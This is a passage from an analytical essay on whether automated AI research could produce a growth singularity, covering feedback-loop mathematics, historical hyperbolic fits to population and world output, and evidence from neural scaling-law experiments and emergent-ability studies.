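If A increases at a rate proportional to A log A, it grows faster than exponentially, because A log A eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of A. For any p above 1, however, A^p eventually exceeds A log A. The relative growth rate is proportional to log A, and therefore to the number of times A has doubled from a value of 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes roughly half a year, the third a third of a year and the hundredth a hundredth of a year. Twenty doublings take about 3.6 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5. The total time increases without limit as the doublings continue, so A never becomes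 infinite in finite time. It grows as a double exponential, which is an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially.

Moravec found this case in 2003, using 1 + log x in place of log x, and also found that squaring the logarithmic factor restores the singularity. Any power above 1 is enough. Multiplying instead by the logarithm of the logarithm produces a triple exponential, still without a singularity, but raising that new factor to a power above 1 brings the singularity back. The same pattern holds for every further layer of logarithms, so the dividing line is close to A log(A) log(log(A)) and so on, which grows only slightly faster than A.

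Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, thought a growth rate of A log A was more plausible than one of A raised to a power above 1. Ord reports that Kurzweil saw double exponential growth in the long-run data and doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A. He adds that this rate would arise only under narrow conditions, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth below it.

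Models based on kA^p leave this case out because in them every superexponential curve has a singularity. This is a property of the formula, not evidence about AI. In practice, the difference between curves with and without a singularity can be small. If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the last, A becomes infinite after two years. Under A log A, which has no singularity, a first doubling of one year leads to a millionfold increase after 3.6 years.

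### Loops that take time

All the equations so far assume that each gain speeds up the next immediately. Ord's main objection is that real feedback takes time to travel around the loop. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the noise grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve describes it well enough. A loop that includes designing, training and testing an AI model can take months or years.

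Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with steps. If A_n is the level after n trips around the loop, then:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 over five trips. This growth is double exponential, but every value is finite. In the smooth version, with one trip as the unit of time, A becomes infinite at the end of the first trip, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

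No choice of f can produce a singularity after a finite number of steps, since each step adds a finite amount. If the generation time, the time one trip takes, never falls below some minimum, then only finitely many trips fit into any period and a singularity is impossible. To allow for loops that get shorter, Ord lets the generation time vary and writes T_n for the length of the nth trip. He then proves that A has a singularity if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

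- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A from successive trips add up to infinity.

Solomonoff's loop of ever faster computers meets the first condition, so it has a singularity even when it runs in steps. Trips lasting 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, do not meet it, because their total time grows without limit. The second condition is easier to meet, because the gains can shrink. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are enough, since their total grows without limit. But gains that halve on every trip, as in the earlier example about Good's machines, have a finite total, so they cannot produce a singularity however short the generations become.

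Even a very large gain per trip can't produce a singularity if the trips shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8 and 2,048, then to a number with 620 digits on the fourth trip, after about two units of time, but there is no singularity. In another example, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity a little after 100 units of time, but one unit before then, A is only about 460. The theorem correctly classifies what happens at infinity, but it is a poor guide to which process would be more dangerous.

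Ord agrees that an explosion without a singularity could be dangerous. Some forecasters therefore ask how many years of ordinary progress might fit into a single year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

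### A growth rate that keeps rising

Ord uses a simple example to show why accelerating growth doesn't establish a singularity. In it, a measure of AI capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Anyone who assumes that dA/dt = kA^p would conclude that p is above 1 and that a singularity is coming.

If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, there is no singularity. The measure, A, grows about 310-fold in the first year and about 81-million-fold in two years, but it is finite at every date. Ord's smooth version of the curve is e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. On that curve, the speed of improvement is proportional to A times the square root of log A, which grows more slowly than even A log A.

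An analyst could notice the problem by re-estimating p each month. The growth rate first doubles from 10% to 20% while the measure rises by 10%, which implies a p of about 8.3. The estimate falls to 3.2 the next month, 2.1 the month after, and about 1.1 by the eleventh month. A singularity requires the growth rate to keep responding to the level of A, but here it depends only on time. The first three months don't reveal the difference, though a steady fall in the estimates eventually would.

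### What happens when the loop stops getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can be brought arbitrarily close to zero. A loop may become much shorter than it is today, but he expects each kind of improvement to still take some minimum time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about how short the loop could become. They point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Ord agrees that this could shorten the loop, but notes that they don't claim it could continue indefinitely.

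Suppose each trip around the loop improves AI by 20%, the first trip takes a year, and each later trip takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many trips then fit into ten years. Now suppose that no trip can take less than a month. The loop reaches that minimum after 24 trips and a little over nine years, when AI is about 80 times as good as at the start. From then on, AI improves exponentially, about ninefold every year, compared with 20% in the first year. After ten years, it is about 410 times as good as at the start.

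Ord considers a path of this kind plausible and divides it into phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly the present pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Growth is superexponential in this phase only.
3. The loop reaches its minimum length. Fully automated research continues at a very fast but constant growth rate.
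4. AI approaches some upper limit and growth levels off.

This sequence depends on each trip adding a constant percentage. If each trip added a constant amount instead, the third phase would be a straight line. A hyperbola might still fit much of the second phase well, and someone who extended it would predict a singularity that never comes. The fitted hyperbola would start to fail before the loop reaches its minimum, when the growth rate begins to rise more slowly.

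### Crowding, bottlenecks and delays

Other recent models cast doubt on whether λ and β stay constant as the number of artificial researchers grows explosively. With a constant λ, doubling the researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, so a large enough team could achieve any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

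In Trammell's model, useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the research inputs themselves or the technology for dividing up the work and putting the results back together. The outcome depends on how fast that technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, the usual result still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens and takes longer.
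- If it only just keeps exponential growth going, automation may raise the growth rate once, without the continuing acceleration.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and results directly, which may allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. They may also become more intelligent. He objects to inferring an explosion, and particularly its date, from historical growth rates alone. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, his model also implies no explosion on fixed inputs. If it has improved faster, the question stays open until someone measures how well research can be parallelised. He says this has barely been studied and proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

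Several scarce inputs could weaken the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. If a 1% gain in software efficiency raises capability by 0.6%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.9%, the strength of that loop is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. The paper adds this to the direct effect of existing technology on new discoveries, which is 1 − β in Jones's model. If β is 0.5, the total is 1.04, just above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. This total is the same quantity as p, except that it can change over time.

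A shortage of human judgement, of data, or of computing power for training, experiments or running AI researchers could reduce it below 1 again. Cunningham and colleagues think this decline is likely, so acceleration might come as a growth spurt. More efficient software could also fail to raise capability if capability has a hard ceiling.

Feedback from outside the laboratory can offset diminishing returns that would otherwise stop software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that make one another more productive, together with an economy that spends part of its growing output on further research. Its simulation, based on trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years if software research is fully automated and other fields are 5% automated. The result holds despite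 bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The calculation shows how much a small amount of automation elsewhere can add, but as a forecast it is subject to all the uncertainty about the constants.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds delay to a model of this type. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. In his model, the reproduction number is the gain that returns through the loop divided by the rate at which research gets harder. With constant values and no delay, his equation reduces to Jones's with AI labour, and the reproduction number is r. Extra money or staff makes research faster but leaves this number unchanged, so very rapid progress does not prove that the loop is amplifying itself.

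The delay τ before a gain returns as better research limits how quickly amplification can happen. A small improvement can't grow at a rate above ln(R)/τ, where R is the reproduction number. If R is 2, the improvement's effect can at most double every year when τ is a year, or every three months when τ is three months. Burtsev also shows that if a research approach has a finite limit, problems near that limit become so hard that R falls below 1 and amplification ends, unless a new approach moves the limit.

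In his model, laboratories that learn from one another can sustain acceleration together even if none could do so alone. For example, if two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from each other's, their combined number is 1.1. Measuring improvement inside only one company could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

### What has to be measured

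Where AI research stands relative to the theoretical thresholds is an empirical question. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from benchmark results by comparing how fast capability is rising with how high it already is. Contrary to their claim, the estimate depends on how the benchmark losses are scaled, because switching to a logarithmic scale such as Elo lowers the p of exponential growth from 1 to 0. The estimate is meaningful only for a measure with a known relation to research output, such as the amount of labour that a given stock of computers can supply.

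Even with a good measure, a forecast needs a precise estimate of p. At an initial growth rate of 10% a year, raising p from 1.1 to 1.5 brings the singularity forward by 80 years, while lowering p to 0.99 removes the singularity. Measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion will happen, so Ord treats a value above 1 as only some evidence for one. He also wants evidence on how p is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report how long their training loops currently take.

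Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies for other figures: how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders currently have to estimate most of these.

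## Hyperbolic fits to population and economic history

Human population and world output are the longest series to which anyone has fitted the growth equation. Both followed a hyperbola closely enough for researchers to calculate a date for the singularity, and the best known of those dates has passed.

### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Most species multiply more slowly as they become crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. People communicate, however, so they can combine against nature, and a larger coalition may be a more effective one. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population. Their best fit was:

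N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the singularity, which the fit put at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That date is Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The University of Illinois alumni magazine *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek", but it was a real fit, with a typical error of about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the number of years left halves, and p in the growth equation is about 2.

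The predicted date also seemed to become more certain as data accumulated. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years. They argued that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and saw no reason for that to change in the next three. But the formula, when extended backwards, puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

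On 13 November 2026 the world had a little over eight billion people.

### When growth left the curve

The table compares the formula with later estimates. Those up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the last three rows use the dates on which the United Nations marked each new billion.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) | Estimate relative to formula |
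|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 78% above |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 17% above |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 | 10% above |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% above |
| October 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 12% below |
| October 2011 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 43% below |
| November 2022 | 45.4 | 8.0 | 82% below |

The forecast of total population held up for more than thirty years after 1960. The population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But its growth rate had fallen below the formula's well before then. The population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, against 1.6% in the formula, and both rates were about 1.9% in the 1970s. In the 1980s the population grew by 1.8% a year, while the formula required 2.4%. The lead built up earlier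 hid this shortfall in the total for another decade. Growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. By 2019 the formula required growth of about 13% a year.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures cited in Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Von Foerster and colleagues had called for families of just over two children, but thought a mechanism to keep the population stable would be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

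### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer, an economist, proposed a mechanism that could have produced the hyperbola. It has three parts:

1. Technology limits population. When farming improves, the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence level.
2. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a larger population has more inventors.
3. An idea costs the same to discover however many people use it, so everyone can benefit from each discovery.

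Together these make the growth rate of technology proportional to the population, and the growth rate of the population proportional to that of technology. If p now stands for population, g for research productivity per person and 1 − α for land's share of output, then:

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

If land's share is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Population growth still accelerates if ideas get harder to find. Kremer considers an extreme case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population's growth rate is then proportional to roughly the two-thirds power of its size, which still leads to a singularity.

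In the first of two tests of the model, Kremer compared growth rates with population levels over a million years and found them roughly proportional until recent decades. Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, finds the strong correlation unsurprising. It is weak evidence for the mechanism because many other things also increased over that time.

Kremer's second test compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia. Tasmania came last and lacked even bone tools and the boomerang, according to Kremer, as quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*. This test bears more directly on the link between people and ideas, but it involves only a handful of regions, which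 also differed in climate, crops and animals.

A fuller version of Kremer's model includes the eventual slowdown. If population takes time to catch up with technology, incomes gradually rise. If richer people choose smaller families, population growth then falls. Rising incomes can therefore end the feedback loop between population and technology well before it reaches a physical limit.

### Roodman's model of world output

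David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to economic output instead of population because he thought output better indicated the capacity to innovate. His main series, in 1990 dollars, starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people producing $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

Earlier researchers mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated the gaps between curve and data as simple errors. In Roodman's model, random shocks such as plagues also change the later course of growth. One of twenty simulated histories explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman estimates that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, and p in the growth equation is 1.55.

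In Roodman's simulations starting from 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes the formula is right, since, as Roodman notes, the simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and predicting the next value. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four values since 1990 were in the low percentiles. If the model were correct, the observed values would be spread evenly across the percentiles, so the industrial revolution looks like a break with the past, and growth since 1990 has been too slow and steady for the model. The fitted line implies growth of more than 6% a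 year in 2019, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. Total output was still close to the line, much as population was in the 1980s.

*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) puts the departure from hyperbolic growth earlier. It plots 1 divided by output, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero. This line fits world output from AD 1000 until about 1955, when growth begins to shift towards a roughly exponential path. On this fit, the industrial revolution did not change the trajectory, so whether it counts as a break depends on the formula chosen.

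Roodman does not expect infinite output, because new techniques take time to spread, as in Ord's stepwise loops. When he added natural resources that growth depletes to his model, the simulated explosion became a collapse. He takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could move sharply in either direction, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

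### Guesswork and separate jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel finds most of the evidence for premodern growth extremely unreliable. He traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Small errors in such figures can change whether growth appears to accelerate. In Kremer's table, the population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The doubling time falls from about 1,850 years in the first period to 1,130 in the second, which suggests acceleration. If the true figure for AD 1 were one and a half times as large, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth would have slowed.

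Garfinkel argues that a single transition around the industrial revolution explains the data at least as well as a continuous hyperbola. If the measurements are sparse enough, steady growth at one rate followed by steady growth at a much higher rate will look like smooth acceleration, a problem that also affects shorter records of AI progress. One commenter on his post accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but replies that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and that a series of separate exponentials needs more parameters than a hyperbola. The Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration, which seems fair.

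If past growth came in separate jumps, another could still follow. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, and suggested that output in the next phase might double within days or weeks. In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may come in episodes, but gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. Two or three jumps are too few to predict when another would happen.

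### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for early signs of a singularity in modern American data. In his model, growth accelerates if computers and software can readily replace other inputs, so that they take a growing share of the economy. If they can't, the slow-moving parts hold everything back, however cheap computing becomes. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derives seven tests from this:

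| Predicted sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | No: it shifts slightly away |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | No: the decline slowed after 2000 |
| Capital rises rapidly relative to output | No |
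| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | No: growth slowed after 2000 |

Even the two positive results implied a distant date for the singularity. Nordhaus defined it as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reached when capital's share of income passed 80%. If that share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would pass 80% around 2100.

The results are good evidence that no economic explosion was under way by 2014, but much weaker evidence about the following decades. Nordhaus extended the two positive trends at a steady pace, although such trends would speed up under the hypothesis he was testing. In his example of an economy heading for a singularity, growth takes about 70 years to go off the chart. His data also end before the current generation of AI systems.

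### Whether AI labour could restore the link

Falling birth rates broke Kremer's loop. Ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer produced more people to have ideas. A report from Open Philanthropy dates the break to the late nineteenth century and uses it to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could revive the old trend by turning money into researchers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, points out that models like Jones's fit both the steady growth since 1880 and such a revival.

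In Roodman's worked example, output feeds back into technology, capital, population and skills, and new technology gets harder to find. Growth still explodes unless each doubling of technology reduces the progress from a given research budget by more than 512-fold. American data for 1930 to 2015 suggest a reduction of about eightfold. If population and skills stop responding to output, Roodman's stability condition lowers the limit to about 1.35-fold, so an eightfold reduction would prevent an explosion. The limit returns to 512-fold if machines bought with output then take over all human work.

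The reply to the demographic objection is therefore sound within limits. The numbers in the example are only illustrative, and its formula lets machines gradually replace people without any remaining human task becoming a bottleneck. The historical record supports the claim that more researchers produce more ideas, but it contains no evidence on whether AI systems can serve as researchers.

### Extrapolating a good fit

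The hyperbola fit two thousand years of population data well, but a simple exponential made in 1960 would have forecast the populations of 1990 and 2022 more accurately. If the population had kept growing at 1.8% a year, its average rate in the 1950s, it would have reached 5.2 billion in 1990. The hyperbola gives 5.0 billion, and the actual population was 5.3 billion. For November 2022, the exponential gives 9.5 billion, about a fifth too many, while the hyperbola gives more than five times the actual population.

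The stated margin of 5.5 years assumed that the formula would continue to hold, and measured only how precisely the data located the singularity. The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the total population did, so a forecaster can detect such a failure earlier by checking the growth rate each decade. The cause was a change in family size, which the formula doesn't include. A forecaster with a good hyperbolic fit to AI progress would likewise need to measure the supposed causes of that progress, beginning with how much additional research each improvement in AI makes possible.

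## What training experiments show about returns to compute and data

The link between resources and performance is the best measured part of the argument for runaway self-improvement. Researchers can rerun the training of an AI model with twice as much compute, and they have done so thousands of times, but no such experiment is possible with the history of population.

### How a scaling experiment works

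Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, divided training sets into portions of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. They searched for the best model for each portion and measured its error on examples it hadn't seen. In translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, the error fell as a power law. Each doubling of the data reduced the error by the same percentage, until the model approached a level of error that more data couldn't remove. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found similar laws for the size of language models and for compute.

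Most later work builds on an experiment by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It had four stages:

1. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).
2. They recorded the final loss of each model.
3. They fitted a formula to the results.
4. They used the fit to predict the best way to spend a larger budget, and trained a large model to check.

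Their formula for the loss, L, is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss.

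"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its fitted scaling law using the compute budget of Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The fit implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better. The resulting model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

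In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the formula's constants by refitting it to 240 results recovered from the coloured dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that its stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their fit raises E from 1.69 to 1.82. With their constants, the reducible loss is 0.182 for Gopher and 0.157 for Chinchilla, which gives total losses of 2.00 and 1.97. Developers have to increase size and data together because, according to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.89.

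### The cost of halving the loss

When developers divide compute well between model size and data, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is compute and γ is the exponent. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute. If γ is 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million times as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about ten years.

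The exponent of 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their power law to the total loss, with no term for the irreducible part that training cannot remove. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out this term can make an exponent look less than half its real size. For example, if only 30% of the total loss is reducible, an exponent of 1/6 on that part looks like 0.05 on the total. The paper's two refits of the Chinchilla data gave a higher exponent for the reducible loss, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) derived a similar value from theory and checked it against the same data.

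| Source of the exponent | What it applies to | Exponent | Compute needed to halve it | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.05 | 1,000,000 times | 10 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, flexible fit | Reducible loss | 0.16 | 76 times | 3.1 |
| Liu and Gore | Reducible loss | 1/6 | 64 times | 3.0 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, standard formula | Reducible loss | 0.178 | 49 times | 2.8 |

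Halving the reducible loss therefore takes far less than the millionfold increase in compute. Halving the total loss isn't possible for a model like Chinchilla, whose loss of 1.97 is already close to the floor of 1.82.

Returns still diminish under every exponent in the table. At an exponent of 1/6, the first 64-fold increase in compute removes half of the reducible loss, the second removes a quarter of the original amount, and the third an eighth. If compute grows fourfold every year, the reducible loss shrinks by about 21% every year, so the total loss approaches its floor without accelerating.

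The curve also leaves out feedback. Its formula predicts loss from compute and data, but has no term for a better model increasing next year's budget or discovering a better way to train. Even if the curve held for another decade, that would not be evidence of runaway progress in AI research. The curve's flatness doesn't rule out runaway progress either, because loss doesn't measure how much research a model can do.

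### Better methods and the slope of the curve

If AI systems discover better training methods, they could create feedback that a learning curve doesn't capture. The size of the effect depends on whether a better method only lowers the curve or also makes it steeper. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that improved designs reduced the error at every quantity of data but left the exponent, which sets the steepness, unchanged.

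Liu and Gore argue that the exponents follow from general features of today's language models, such as the function that turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities. In their account, one part of the reducible loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the data and another in inverse proportion to the cube root of the model's size, and together these give the exponent of 1/6 for compute. Changes to the data or the design alter only the coefficients that multiply each term. The formula fits several families of models well, but Liu and Gore call it a hypothesis that needs more verification.

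An AI system could speed up progress considerably without changing the scaling exponent if it kept finding methods that lower the whole loss curve. The curve is so flat that lowering it slightly has the same effect as adding a lot of compute. At an exponent of 1/6, cutting the reducible loss by 10% at every scale is equivalent to using 1.9 times as much compute, and halving it is equivalent to using 64 times as much.

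Other researchers think the slope depends on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models on artificial text of increasing complexity. The exponent for model size fell from about 1 on the simplest text to 0.5 or less on real English, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponent from two statistical properties of a text, and their prediction closely matched experiments on two collections of English. If they are right, better data might steepen the curve. With a compute exponent of 1/3 instead of 1/6, each halving would take eight times the compute instead of 64 times, but returns would still diminish because the curve would still be a power law.

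### How far predictions from small runs have held

Forecasts of loss have been fairly accurate when extrapolated moderately beyond the fitted range. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) tests one on an unusual kind of network whose units communicate in pulses. A curve fitted at four compute budgets predicted a loss of 2.74 for a model trained with ten times the largest budget, and the measured loss was 2.76.

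Small models can also be informative, although they require far more careful tuning than researchers usually do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. The method worked when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With only four, no scaling law was visible, because small models are very sensitive to their settings and most of the runs were badly tuned.

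Repeated estimates from the same experiment diverged when extrapolated further. A long forecast depends mainly on the irreducible loss, and small models' losses are too far above it to estimate it reliably. Lourie and colleagues encountered this problem when comparing two language model designs. One design appeared to overtake the other at sizes they hadn't tested if they allowed each its own irreducible loss, but the other stayed ahead if they assumed that both had the same one.

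A curve can also fit results across a very wide range and still lead to poor advice about large models. Kaplan and colleagues reported that their law for compute held across eight orders of magnitude. From the same experiments, they concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, much of the disagreement comes from an apparently minor choice about whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model.

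Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective compute would grow ten-billionfold, or by ten orders of magnitude, if recent trends lasted another decade. The successful forecasts described here covered about one order of magnitude.

### Why progress can still look fast

Progress can be rapid even when the learning curve is flat, partly because developers keep multiplying their compute and finding methods that lower the curve.

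A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's total loss is only 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored at least 7 percentage points higher on MMLU. Much of the loss comes from words no model could predict, so a small change in average loss can hide a large change on the few words that require knowledge or reasoning.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a formula that links compute directly to test scores:

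−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants for each test. Suppose a model scores 10%. Increasing compute enough to divide the right-hand side by ten raises the score to 79%, and another increase by the same factor raises it to 98%. One such step earlier, the score would have been practically zero. Scores on this test would therefore stay near zero, rise sharply and then level off, even though they follow one smooth formula throughout.

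To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and gave them twelve popular tests. They fitted the curves to the runs that used less compute, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) where performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to predict or showed no trend. On one common-sense test, one group's models gave erratic results and another's gave a clean curve, even though the two groups trained on several of the same text collections.

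The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used a consistent training method and a short list of well-known tests. They also excluded from the fit any model that scored within five points of chance, which removes the range where a sudden jump would begin. Their success shows that a developer can forecast many scores once its models have started to succeed at a test, but it isn't evidence that anyone can forecast when a model will first succeed.

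### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. If abilities can appear without warning, extrapolating a smooth curve could fail to predict the ability that allows AI systems to take over research.

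Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If each token is independently right with the same probability, the score changes as follows:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
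| 99% | 90% |

An increase in a model's per-token accuracy from 70% to 80% is as large as one from 80% to 90%, but the first hardly shows in a score that gives no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth.

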